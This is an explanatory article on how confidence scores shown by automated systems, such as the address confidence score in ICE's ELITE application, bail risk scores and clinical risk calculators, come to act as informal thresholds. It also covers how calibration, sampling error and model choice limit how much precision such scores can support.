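# Displayed confidence scores in automated decision systems and how they become informal thresholds

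## What a displayed score is and how it enters a decision

A *displayed score* is any number about a case that a system shows to the person deciding that case. Software now shows such scores in many official decisions. A judge setting bail may see a risk score, which gives the predicted chance that the defendant will miss court. A nurse may see a similar score for a patient's chance of getting worse overnight. Agencies commonly describe the score as one piece of information among several, but officials may start to treat a particular value as an unwritten rule.

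### An address with a score of 98.95

In January 2026, *‘ELITE’*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, described an application that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it might deport. The data-analysis company Palantir makes the application, which is called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). When an officer selects a pin on a map, a dossier opens with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and full address. Next to the address are its source and an "address confidence score" out of 100. ICE's user guide has two examples, 98.95 and 77.25. A *confidence score* is a displayed score that the system presents as a measure of how reliable its output is.

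404 Media obtained that guide and later published a version of it in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to the site, the guide says the score depends on where the address came from and how recent the data are. The site's account gives no formula and doesn't explain how much a good source counts against an old date. It also doesn't mention anyone at ICE or Palantir checking a sample of scored addresses to see how many were right. Eight months later, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) wrote in *From Records to Raids* that the public still had no information about the system's accuracy, its precise data sources or officers' training in using it. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that by then the application came as standard on every deportation officer's phone.

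With so little information, people have supplied their own meanings for the number. Loftus takes it as a measure of how accurate the information on a target is. *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain*, in Biometric Update, describes it as the likelihood that the person is currently at the address. An ICE officer identified in court records as JB, testifying in December 2025 about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, said the tool "gives you a probability" and spoke of the likelihood of people "actually being there".

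The chance that a person lives at a recorded address is different from the chance that he is home when officers arrive. A man who works nights may live at the address but be out when they come before dawn. A score of 98.95 might be about right for the chance that he lives there but badly off for the chance that he is home.

None of the readings bears on whether ICE may lawfully deport him. The guide does instruct officers to carry out due diligence on each target and confirm "removability" before they act. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarizes a federal judge's opinion in the Woodburn case, where officers had testified that ELITE plots people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it could apply to someone who immigrated lawfully and later became a citizen. The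 removability check matters because the address score can be high, and correct, for a person ICE has no power to remove.

### From a record to an arrest report

A displayed score is produced and used in several steps, and its meaning can change at each one, starting with the data. ELITE takes in addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, from the agency that processes immigration applications, and from a source named CLEAR, which is probably a commercial Thomson Reuters product. The health records include Medicaid data, according to *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026). People gave those addresses to get medical coverage, and some have presumably moved since. The public *AI Use Case Inventory* of DHS, ICE's parent department, lists a further source in its entry for ELITE. Commercial language models extract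 addresses from criminal records such as rap sheets and warrants. If a model misreads a house number on a warrant, every later step uses the wrong address.

The model then outputs a raw number. Developers fit a statistical model by taking past cases with known outcomes and finding the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The model applies those weights to the new case to get its number. But a number can also come from a points table that somebody wrote. Suppose an analyst gave 99 points to any address from a federal benefits record and took off one point for each month since the last update, counting part-months by the day. The result would run from 0 to 99 with decimals, depend on source and recency, and look exactly like ELITE's examples. The analyst could produce it without checking any addresses. It is unclear from the published accounts whether ELITE's score comes from fitting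 or from something like this table.

Developers then transform the raw output before anyone sees it. They may multiply it by 100, round it, replace it with a rank or attach a label. For example, a model might give a defendant a 0.0731 chance of some outcome, in a population where 85 percent of people get a lower figure. One screen could show "7%". Another could show "9 out of 10", because the defendant falls in the ninth tenth of the population. A third could show "high". All three accurately reflect the same output, but a judge who saw "7%" would hardly guess that a colleague was looking at "9 out of 10" for the same defendant. Nobody could work out the 7 percent from the "9" alone.

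The display also gives the score a context. In ELITE, an officer can open one dossier, which shows the score beside the source of the address, or draw a shape on the map and bring up everyone inside it. JB testified about the second use, saying that the application shows how many people are in an area and how likely they are to be there, and that officers prefer the denser places. For an officer who works this way, individual scores partly merge into an impression of the neighborhood.

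More than one person usually then takes part in the decision. According to 404 Media's account of the guide, officers build a list of targets, supervisors approve the selections, and officers make the arrests. DHS states that officers review and validate the AI's output before acting on it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which summarizes the published guide, notes that officers may need to turn off ELITE's normal safeguards in "special operations" against groups that ICE's leadership has selected.

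The process ends with a record of the action, which may not reflect what happened. In Woodburn, the arresting team wrote that the woman they had pulled from a van had entered the country unlawfully. The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy* reported that she had come on a valid visa. In November 2026, the judge in her case, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that an ICE officer had lied in an arrest report and questioned the truthfulness of all the arrest reports ICE had produced in Oregon, according to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026). Neither problem concerned a score, but anyone trying to establish what part a score played in an arrest will have to start from reports like these.

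### Four numbers that look alike

An "80" on a screen can be at least four different things, and the screen often gives no hint which.

A displayed score can be a probability. If a heart-disease calculator shows 12 percent for a patient, the figure means that about 12 in 100 similar patients will have a heart attack or a stroke within the stated number of years. The figure can be wrong, and a doctor could check it by following enough similar patients for that long and counting how many have either.

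A displayed score can be a rank, which shows only where a case falls relative to others. Courts often see deciles, from 1 to 10, and one child welfare score runs from 1 to 20. A defendant in decile 10 scored higher than about 90 percent of some comparison group, but the defendant's chance of the predicted outcome may still be small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people will go on to commit a violent offense, and a model is good enough to place 8 of those 20 in the top decile. That decile holds 100 people, so a person with the highest possible score has an 8 percent chance of committing a violent offense.

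A displayed score can be a similarity score, which measures how alike two items are under one algorithm. Facial recognition software, for example, produces one when it compares two photographs. A score of 80 does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that the photographs show the same person.

Finally, it can be a data-quality or match score, which concerns a record rather than a person's future. Ideon, a company that supplies data on health insurance networks, sells one for the addresses of doctors and other providers. According to its documentation, *Address Confidence Scores*, the company built the scores with machine learning and manually verified data, and users see High, Medium or Low. The labels can therefore be tested against addresses that someone has checked by hand.

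It is hard to tell whether ELITE's score measures data quality or the probability that an address is correct. The score is based on source and recency, as one would expect of a data-quality score, but its scale looks like a percentage, and JB, who used it in the field, took it for a probability. It could be both only if its makers had matched each value to the share of addresses that proved correct. Without that step, a score of 77.25 means little more than that the address came from a better or fresher record than an address with a score of 60.

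### Calibration, base rate and the two errors

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives many cases a 30 percent chance of being positive, and about 30 percent of them turn out positive, the system is calibrated at that point on its scale. Testing an address score this way would be simple but laborious. Someone would first have to decide which meaning of "correct" to use, then take several hundred addresses with scores near 77 and check whether about 77 percent of them were correct.

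In an invented example, a court releases 100 people before trial. A risk system shows a 70 percent chance of a missed court date for 20 of them and a 5 percent chance for the other 80. The court treats the 20 as flagged. A clerk later counts who came to court.

| | Missed court | Came to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 70%) | 14 | 6 (false positives) | 20 |
| Not flagged (score 5%) | 4 (false negatives) | 76 | 80 |
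| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The *base rate* is how common the outcome is among all the cases, here 18 in 100. A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, like the six people who looked likely to miss court but came. A *false negative* is a case wrongly passed over, and here there are four. The two errors affect different people. If a flag leads to jail, the false positives harm the six people flagged, while the four false negatives harm the court and sometimes a victim.

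The scores in the table are calibrated, since 14 of 20 is 70 percent and 4 of 80 is 5 percent. Calibration is useful, but a system that showed 18 percent for every defendant would also be perfectly calibrated, and it would be useless for telling one defendant from another. Calibration also allows many individual mistakes. Six of the 20 flagged people, or 30 percent, came to court. Those six are about 7 percent of all 82 people who came, which is what statisticians call the "false positive rate". An agency that quotes 7 percent and a critic who quotes 30 percent may both be correct.

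Calibration can also fail when a system is used in a new place. Suppose a second court adopts the same software, and only 2 percent of its defendants miss their dates, but the software still catches the same share of those who miss (14 in 18) and wrongly flags the same share of those who come (6 in 82). Out of 1,000 defendants, 20 will miss court, and the software flags about 16 of them. It also flags about 72 of the 980 who come. Around 18 percent of the roughly 88 flagged people miss court, but the screen still shows 70.

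### Prediction, recommendation, threshold

A *prediction* is a claim about what is likely, for example that a defendant has a 70 percent chance of missing court. A *recommendation* is an action that the system or a policy advises, such as a text-message reminder or detention. To get from a prediction to a recommendation, somebody has to judge how bad each error would be, so two courts could reasonably respond differently to the same 70 percent prediction.

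The judgment can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the loss from acting when there was no need, and *b* the loss from failing to act when there was. If the probability of the bad outcome is *p*, acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*) × *a* is smaller than *p* × *b*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). The cut-off is 20 percent if a missed case is four times as bad as a needless intervention, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad. Every cut-off on a probability scale therefore implies a ratio between the two losses, whether or not anyone stated it. The formula also requires a calibrated probability. A decile or a score for the quality of a record does not supply *p*, so the formula cannot justify a cut-off at "80" on such a scale.

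An *official threshold* is a score at which written policy or the system's own settings change what happens to a case. Examples would be a court rule that everyone in decile 8 or above sees a judge before release, or a default in mapping software that hides every pin with a score below 50, even if no officer knew about it. An *informal threshold* is a score at which decisions change in practice without a written rule or setting to change them. It may be one officer's habit or a whole office's. The change may be partial, as when officials act on a third of cases just below some number and two thirds of cases just above it.

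404 Media's account of the ELITE guide contains no minimum score, so there is no documented official threshold. The closest evidence of an informal one is JB's testimony that if there is a single pin at a house and the likelihood that the person lives there is "like 10 percent", then "you're not going to go there." This is one officer's report of a habit, given while explaining why officers favor crowded places, and the 10 percent sounds like an example rather than a cutoff. He also testified that the application could show 100 percent and be wrong, and that officers still do their checks. Biometric Update goes further and states that ICE uses the score to decide whether to visit an address at all. JB's remark supports this for very low scores but doesn't show what officers do with a 60 or an 85.

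DHS says ELITE's outputs "do not serve as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on individuals. This wording follows a test in the Trump administration's AI memo. As FedScoop explains in *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the memo classes a use of AI as high-impact, and requires extra risk controls, when its output is a principal basis for such decisions. The inventory entry describes ELITE's outputs as "normalized address data" and does not mention a confidence score. In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Feng and Stanley (2026) argue that the entry appears to understate the product considerably and that promised human oversight tends to fall away in practice. They may well be right about ELITE, but their argument and the department's assurance both concern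 how officers use a displayed number, which neither a user guide nor an inventory can establish.

A score meant as one input to a decision can become the rule, and detecting this is harder than defining when it happens. An unvisited house looks the same whether an officer skipped it because of its score or after making his own checks.

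## How much precision a score can support

ICE's user guide for ELITE shows one address with a score of 77.25. Software can display any number of decimals, however weak the evidence behind the score, so the two decimals don't show that the system can distinguish 77.25 from 77.20. An officer who skips every house below a certain score relies on such small differences whenever a house scores near the cutoff. A score can be unreliable because it is based on few past cases, because the whole scale runs too high or too low, or because an equally accurate model would have given the same person a different score. Some scores, even precise ones, also don't measure what the official wants to know.

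### Two hundred past cases

Suppose a court's risk system shows "15.3%" for a defendant's chance of missing court. The court has records on 200 past defendants with similar scores, and 30 of them (15 percent) missed court. The extra 0.3 comes from the model, which gives slightly different figures to different members of the group. Another 200 defendants of exactly the same kind might easily have included 24 or 37 who missed court.

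A *confidence interval* measures this sampling error. It is a range that comes from a procedure which, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95 percent. For a proportion, statisticians often use a formula that Wilson published in 1927. With *n* past cases, an observed rate *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the two ends are:

[ *p* + *z*² / (2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / (4*n*²) ) ] / ( 1 + *z*² / *n* )

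For a rate of 0.15 and 200 cases, this gives 0.157 plus or minus 0.049, or about 10.7 to 20.6 percent. Defendants with this score might miss court at a rate of one in nine or one in five, and the court couldn't tell which from its records. The interval is about 10 percentage points wide, more than 30 times the 0.3 points shown on the screen.

A court needs about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) compares a real group of 107 offenders, of whom 14 reoffended, with an imaginary group of 100,000 who reoffended at the same rate of 13 percent. The interval for the real group runs from 8 to 21 percent. The interval for the imaginary group runs from 12.8 to 13.2 percent, so even 100,000 people would leave the first decimal place uncertain.

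These counts refer to past cases near the score in question. A vendor may advertise 20,000 cases and have only 200 near 15 percent. A statistical model can give a somewhat more precise estimate than those 200 alone by also using cases from the rest of the scale. Imrey and Dawid show the gain with the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a test that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35 percent) committed further violence, and the Wilson interval runs from 27 to 44 percent. When Imrey and Dawid fitted one smooth curve through all nine categories, the interval for the fifth shrank to 27 to 35 percent. This gain assumes that risk rises in equal steps (on the log-odds scale) from each category to the next. The observed 35 percent is at the top of the narrower interval, which may be chance or may mean that the curve is a little too low there.

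The opposite problem arises when developers fit a model with many inputs to a small dataset. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack twice, once on 40,830 patients and once on 500 of them. They then used *bootstrapping*, drawing 10,000 new datasets of the same size from each original by picking patients at random, with repeats allowed, and rebuilding the model on every one. This gave each patient 10,000 estimates, whose spread shows how much the patient's score depends on which people were sampled. The model built on 500 patients gave one person a 24 percent chance of dying, with an interval of about 8 to 58 percent. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, argue that many medical models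 come from datasets too small to give stable estimates, and that the instability eventually appears as wrong predictions in new patients.

The same score can also be more uncertain for one person than for another. Riley and colleagues cite a model of emergency care after chemotherapy whose estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. Some tools show this uncertainty as a range. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, gives an imaginary 54-year-old a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a range of 47.7 to 69.3 percent. IMPACT, another head injury calculator, gives only a single figure.

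When a decision depends on a cut-off, a difference of less than one percentage point can settle it. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5 percent or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1 percent, so he should have the biopsy, but the average of his bootstrap estimates is 4.7 percent, which is below his cut-off. They prefer the average because it takes the model's uncertainty into account. Their reasoning is sound, but neither figure is, in effect, a clear guide for a patient whose treatment depends on a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

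### When the scale itself is off

A Wilson interval accounts only for sampling error. If a court buys a model fitted to another city's defendants, the displayed figure can fall well outside the interval. Riley and colleagues give an example from a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among new patients to whom the model gave a 20 percent risk, the actual rate was between about 25 and 45 percent. The model did better at the top of the scale, where patients given an 80 percent risk had an actual rate between 78 and 100 percent. A doctor who saw "20%" would have seen a figure that was too low for the group as a whole, and more decimal places would not have corrected it.

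Researchers commonly summarize such gaps with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). They sort the cases into bins by displayed score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the observed rate, ignoring its sign, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | observed rate in bin *b* − average score in bin *b* |

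Here *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in a bin and *N* is the total number of cases. The following example uses an invented test with 1,000 cases.

| Cases in bin | Average score | Observed rate | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| 300 | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 200 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | | | | ECE = 8.0 points |

The average error of 8 points understates the error for people with high scores. Among those who score 90, the true figure is about 70. A score of 10 may be accurate, since the Wilson interval for 60 events in 500 cases runs from 9.4 to 15.1 percent. An agency should therefore publish the results for each bin along with the average. It should also explain how it chose the bins, because errors within a wide bin can cancel out. If half the cases in the middle bin scored 40 and had an event rate of 60 percent, while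 the other half scored 60 and had an event rate of 40 percent, the bin would show no gap between scores and outcomes.

For neural networks, researchers usually apply the measure by comparing the confidence a network assigns to its chosen answers with the share of those answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, and that calibration tended to be worse in larger networks. These findings describe the networks of 2017, so an agency cannot assume they hold for a system it buys now, but they show that calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging whether answers displayed with "95%" confidence are right 95 percent of the time.

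Guo and colleagues also tested a simple repair, *temperature scaling*. The developer converts each probability to log-odds, divides the log-odds by a single number, and converts the result back. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 95 percent into 81 percent and 60 percent into 55 percent. The developer picks the number that best fits cases held back from training. Accuracy stays the same because the repair doesn't change which answer the network ranks highest. Guo and colleagues found that it often worked better than more elaborate methods. But because the same number applies to every case, temperature scaling can't correct a network that is overconfident about blurred photographs and underconfident about sharp ones.

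The same count can test the confidence that a language model states about its own answer. For example, an agency could prompt a model that extracts addresses for ELITE to attach a percentage to each one. The model would generate the percentage as it generates the rest of its text, without looking up how often earlier answers marked "90%" were correct. Training may still have made the percentages roughly right, but someone has to check. Suppose a clerk checks 400 addresses marked "90%" and finds 300 correct. The observed rate is 75 percent, with an interval of 70.5 to 79.0, so the stated figure is clearly too high for this task.

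A phrase such as "fairly sure" also has no frequency attached to it until someone counts how often the answers given with it are right. An agency could instead use the probability that the model assigns to the characters of an address, but that probability applies to one exact spelling, so "Oak St." and "Oak Street" split it even though both are correct. Whichever figure the agency picks, a good result on quiz questions gives it little reason to trust the figure for smudged house numbers, and it would have to check the figure again when the vendor replaced the model.

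### Equally accurate models

A developer building a risk model must choose which inputs to include, which kind of equation to fit, and much else. Other reasonable choices would often have produced a model that performed as well overall but made different predictions for some people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity*. They set a limit on how much less accurate than the best model a model can be, for example one percent, and search all the models within that limit for conflicting predictions.

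They use two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. Ambiguity is usually larger, since one model may change the prediction for Ann and another for Bob. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their results for a dataset from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal defendants. Switching to a model one percent less accurate could change over 17 percent of predictions, and 44 percent of predictions depended on which model the developer chose.

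Two models can display different probabilities for the same person even when their yes-or-no predictions agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that classify every case alike, although one gives a certain person a risk of 9.3 percent and the other 40.0 percent. With a cut-off at 50 percent, the difference would not affect the decision, but an official who had privately settled on 20 percent would act on one figure and not on the other.

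The best evidence on how much real scores change when a model is built differently comes from medicine. In England, national guidelines recommend that family doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with a calculator called QRISK2 and consider a statin if the risk is 10 percent or more. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt the calculator from the records of nearly 3.9 million patients. Model A used the same inputs as QRISK2. Later models added conditions such as migraine and severe mental illness, then anxiety and alcohol abuse, then the calendar date, then the region where the patient lived. Model F kept all of these inputs and changed how missing measurements were filled in, including the cholesterol ratio, which was recorded for fewer than four in ten patients. QRISK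 replaces a missing value with an average, while Model F estimated it from the rest of the patient's record.

Women with a risk of 9 to 10 percent under model A had an average confidence interval of 9.1 to 9.9 percent. The interval was narrow because the data included almost two million women, which left very little sampling error. But under model F, the middle 95 percent of the same women had risks from 4.4 to 16.3 percent. The corresponding range for men was 4.6 to 15.8 percent. The usual measure of performance is the chance that a model puts a random pair of patients in the right order, and for women it only went from 0.86 to 0.87. This measure covers everyone from 25 to 84, so the ordering presumably depends mostly on age.

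Part of the range comes from a calibration error that a developer can correct, not from arbitrary choice. Heart disease had been falling by about 4 percent a year, and model A did not account for this, so its figures for recent patients were too high. The correction has a large effect. Pate and colleagues estimate that of the 6.65 million people in England at or above 10 percent under model A in 2016, 3.79 million would fall below 10 percent under model F. But much of the spread was present before the date was added to the model. Adding only medical history and records of health care use already gave women at 9 to 10 percent scores ranging from 7.7 to 16.1 percent. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* also found that patients' scores changed substantially once the newer QRISK3 model took account of differences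 between medical practices.

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared machine-learning and statistical techniques on the records of 3.6 million patients. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, all 19 models did well enough for the population as a whole. But for patients with a risk of 9.5 to 10.5 percent on a conventional risk calculator, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) estimated 2.9 to 9.2 percent, and a neural network estimated 2.4 to 7.2 percent.

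Both of those ranges lie entirely below the conventional one, which suggests a common cause. The University of Manchester's *'Revolutionary' algorithms underestimate risk to patients* identifies the cause as *censoring*, which happens when patients move away or change doctors. Many machine-learning models can't allow for this. If a model treats a man who left after two years as healthy for all ten, it will underestimate risk. Of 223,815 patients above 7.5 percent on QRISK, 57.8 percent would fall below that level under the machine-learning models. The BMJ's *Further scrutiny needed before they are used to make clinical decisions* (2020) quotes the researchers' warning that "arbitrarily selecting another modelling technique" could change treatment. The warning is fair, but a hospital choosing between these techniques has a reason to reject those that ignore censoring. Strictly speaking, multiplicity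 refers only to the differences that remain after a developer has removed the models with known faults.

### One face among 19 million

A similarity score has a further problem, which more data and better calibration of the algorithm's output would not solve. Suppose police compare a photograph of an unknown man with 19 million stored faces, and the software returns every face that scores 80 or more. Assume a *false match rate* of one in a million at that setting, so that one in a million comparisons between two different people reaches 80. The expected number of wrong candidates is:

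19,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 19

The calculation assumes that each stored face belongs to a different person, that the software returns everyone who passes, and that the one-in-a-million rate holds for this photograph and this collection. The last assumption could fail if the picture is blurred or the database includes the man's brothers. The average is 19 even if the comparisons aren't independent. If they are independent, the chance that a search returns no wrong candidates is about six in a billion.

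Now suppose the man is in the database and the software finds him. The police get about 20 candidates with scores of 80 or more, and one of them is right, so a candidate picked from that list has a 5 percent chance of being the man. If the police run the same photograph against 1,000 employees of a firm where he is known to work, they can expect only 0.001 wrong candidates, and a candidate who scores 80 or more has a 99.9 percent chance of being him. The same score therefore goes with very different probabilities in the two searches. If he is in neither collection, the probability is zero in both.

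In general, the odds that a candidate is the right person equal the starting odds, before the comparison, multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is how many times more often same-person pairs reach that score than different-person pairs do. In the large search, the starting odds are 1 to 19 million and the ratio is a million, so the resulting odds are 1 to 19. The algorithm can supply at most the ratio, because the starting odds depend on who is in the database and what else the police know, such as whether the man was in the city that day.

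The police could require a higher score, which would reduce the number of wrong candidates but also cause the software to miss more true matches. They could look only at the top candidate, but if the man they are looking for isn't in the database, that candidate will be an innocent person.

### An interval for one person

A judge deciding about one defendant may want to know the margin of error on that defendant's own risk. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to calculate it for violent offenders. They put the observed rates from VRAG and a similar test, Static-99, into Wilson's formula with *n* = 1, treating each person as a sample of one. For VRAG's fifth category, the group interval of 27 to 44 percent became an "individual" interval of 3 to 91 percent. They concluded that margins this wide made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. If they were right, the same objection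 would apply to nearly every risk score about a person.

Imrey and Dawid reject applying Wilson's formula to one person. The formula requires a count of real outcomes, and a 35 percent reoffending rate in a sample of one would mean 0.35 of a reoffender. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. If the true risk is 20 percent, a supposed 95 percent interval from one person contains it only 80 percent of the time. Their main objection is that the formula estimates the rate for a group whatever the value of *n*, so entering a smaller number doesn't turn the result into one member's risk.

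They go on to argue that no other formula could produce an interval for one person's risk from these data. Suppose 60 percent of a group reoffends. Perhaps every member had a 60 percent risk, or perhaps 60 percent were bound to reoffend and the other 40 percent were bound not to. Either way, if a researcher picks two members at random, the chance that both reoffend is 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16. Observing more people once each would never distinguish the two possibilities, but observing each person five times would, because people whose behavior was fixed would give the same result every time. Doctors can make repeated observations like these for migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court can't release a violent man five times to see whether he reoffends. The data therefore provide no interval for his own risk, rather than a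 very wide one.

Hanson and Howard had pointed out in 2010 that, because a person either reoffends or doesn't, an interval meant to cover 95 percent of his possible outcomes must run from 0 to 1 whenever his risk is between 5 and 95 percent. They imagined a test that sorts offenders, without error, into a group with a 94 percent risk and another with a 6 percent risk. Such a test would transform the work of prisons and parole boards, yet its individual intervals would overlap completely. A score can therefore be useful even when its individual intervals are wide.

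A narrow interval for a score group can still conceal large differences among its members. Hanson and Howard themselves describe a bin that mixes coins from two machines, one producing coins that land heads 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Ten thousand flips would give a rate close to 50 percent, with a margin of about one point, though no coin in the bin is fair. Similarly, Pate and colleagues found that women with predicted risks of 9 to 10 percent had predictions ranging from 4.4 to 16.3 percent once extra inputs were added. The new figures are still group rates, but for narrower groups. Imrey and Dawid call such a figure *individualized* rather than individual, and blame much of the dispute on phrases like "her risk", which make it sound like a property of the person. The intervals that Riley and colleagues recommend are individualized in the same sense. They describe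 uncertainty about the rate among people with the same recorded characteristics, and a judge can use that rate without believing that it captures everything about the defendant.

### How many digits to show

Scores should be rounded so that the step between one displayed value and the next is at least as wide as the 95 percent interval for people with that score. If the interval is ten points wide, displayed values should be at least ten points apart.

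| Past cases near the score | 95% interval | Smallest round step | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.7–20.6% | 10 points | between 10 and 20% |
| 2,000 | 13.5–16.6% | 5 points | about 15% |
| 20,000 | 14.5–15.5% | 1 point | 15% |
| 2,000,000 | 14.95–15.05% | 0.1 point | 15.0% |

Each additional digit requires about a hundred times as many cases. For a step *s* and a rate *p*, both written as fractions, the number of cases needed is roughly 15.4 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*². To justify the "15.3%" in the first example, the court would need about two million past defendants with scores near that value. An agency that finds the rule too strict could halve the step, provided it tells users that the neighboring values are also quite possible.

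The interval should include more than sampling error. If a calibration test finds a larger gap, or if equally good models spread the same people over a wider range, the larger figure should determine the rounding step. On sampling error alone, model A's range of 9.1 to 9.9 percent would justify showing whole percentages. The range of 4.4 to 16.3 percent under model F is nearly 12 points wide, so even rounding to the nearest ten percentage points is a little too precise, at least until the developer has corrected for the falling rate of heart disease.

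Rounding can make a trivial difference look large. If a screen rounded to the nearest ten, two patients at 14.9 and 15.1 percent would appear as 10 and 20. Showing a range around each figure avoids this. The software can also keep the unrounded figure for its calculations, since the best single estimate is still the right input for weighing the losses from acting and not acting. A separate test is needed to tell whether a small gap between two people's scores means anything.

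The rule applies only to numbers that someone has compared with outcomes. Software may give the same two photographs the same similarity score to four decimals every time, but that doesn't support any percentage for the chance that they show the same man. Similarly, unless ICE or Palantir has checked a sample of addresses without publishing the result, no past cases support ELITE's score of 77.25, and an officer would do better to use the address's source and the date of the record.

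## How people read a single figure

An immigration officer who sees an address with a score of 77.25 may take the decimals as a sign that the score is reliable. People make the same inference in conversation. If a colleague says that a house is "eleven and a half minutes away", she seems to have timed the drive, whereas "about ten minutes" sounds like a rough guess. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people treat a precise number as a sign of the speaker's confidence. This inference is often sound between people, because someone who is guessing rarely gives such a precise number, but it is unsound for software, which can print decimals beside any guess.

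A screen can also state confidence directly, by putting "90%" next to an answer. In the usual experiment, volunteers see an AI system's answer with a percentage and decide whether to accept the answer. The recent experiments show how people interpret the percentage, and how far experience corrects them when it is misleading. They don't compare 77 with 77.25, so they don't show what the decimals add.

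### Better percentages, much the same behavior

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the first results were mixed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence with each prediction helped people match their trust to its actual performance. This alone did not improve the decisions they made with the model, partly because people also needed knowledge of their own that could make up for its errors. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the confidence of individual predictions had very little effect on trust, and that the model's overall accuracy, both stated and observed, mattered more. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) cites the same two studies as evidence that people accept high-confidence predictions and reject low-confidence ones. Both accounts could be right, since people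 can follow a system's high-confidence predictions without trusting the system more than before.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether correcting a model's percentages changes what people do with them. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. They calibrated both with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each raw score with a corrected one but never reverses the order of two cases. This reduced the expected calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

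In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity on 20 different days. For each day they saw the predicted chance of rain, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 people played bank officers. They rated each application from the borrower's details, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their rating. They earned up to ten cents for a good decision and lost up to ten cents for a bad one. Different groups saw different versions of the numbers.

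Calibration made almost no difference. Participants' ratings tracked the calibrated numbers about as closely as the raw ones (slightly more for rain, slightly less for loans), and participants didn't report more trust.

Nizri and colleagues found that people didn't follow calibrated probabilities more closely than uncalibrated ones, but the choice of measure may explain part of this result. They calculated the correlation between the probabilities each participant saw and their ratings, and a correlation stays the same when every number drops by the same amount. Suppose a raw model shows 90, 70 and 50 percent on three days, while a corrected one shows 80, 60 and 40. A woman planning a picnic rates her chance of canceling at 5, 4 and 3 with the first model and at 4, 3 and 2 with the second. The correction lowers her rating on all three days, yet the correlation is perfect both times. Calibration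 may therefore have changed participants' decisions without changing the correlation.

One version did raise the correlation, and it did so by distorting the numbers on purpose. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If *p* is the stated probability, the weight a person gives it is:

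*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / ( *p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ )^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans, which makes a stated 90 percent feel like 79 percent and 10 percent feel like 17 percent. They applied an approximate inverse of the formula before showing each number, so a calibrated 80 percent would appear as about 94 percent and a calibrated 20 percent as about 13 percent. In both tasks, ratings tracked the adjusted numbers significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

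An agency would have trouble using a screen that shows 94 for events that happen 80 percent of the time. The figure fails the ordinary test of calibration, and a judge who quoted it in a written order would overstate the risk. Closer agreement with a model also improves decisions only when the model is accurate enough to rely on.

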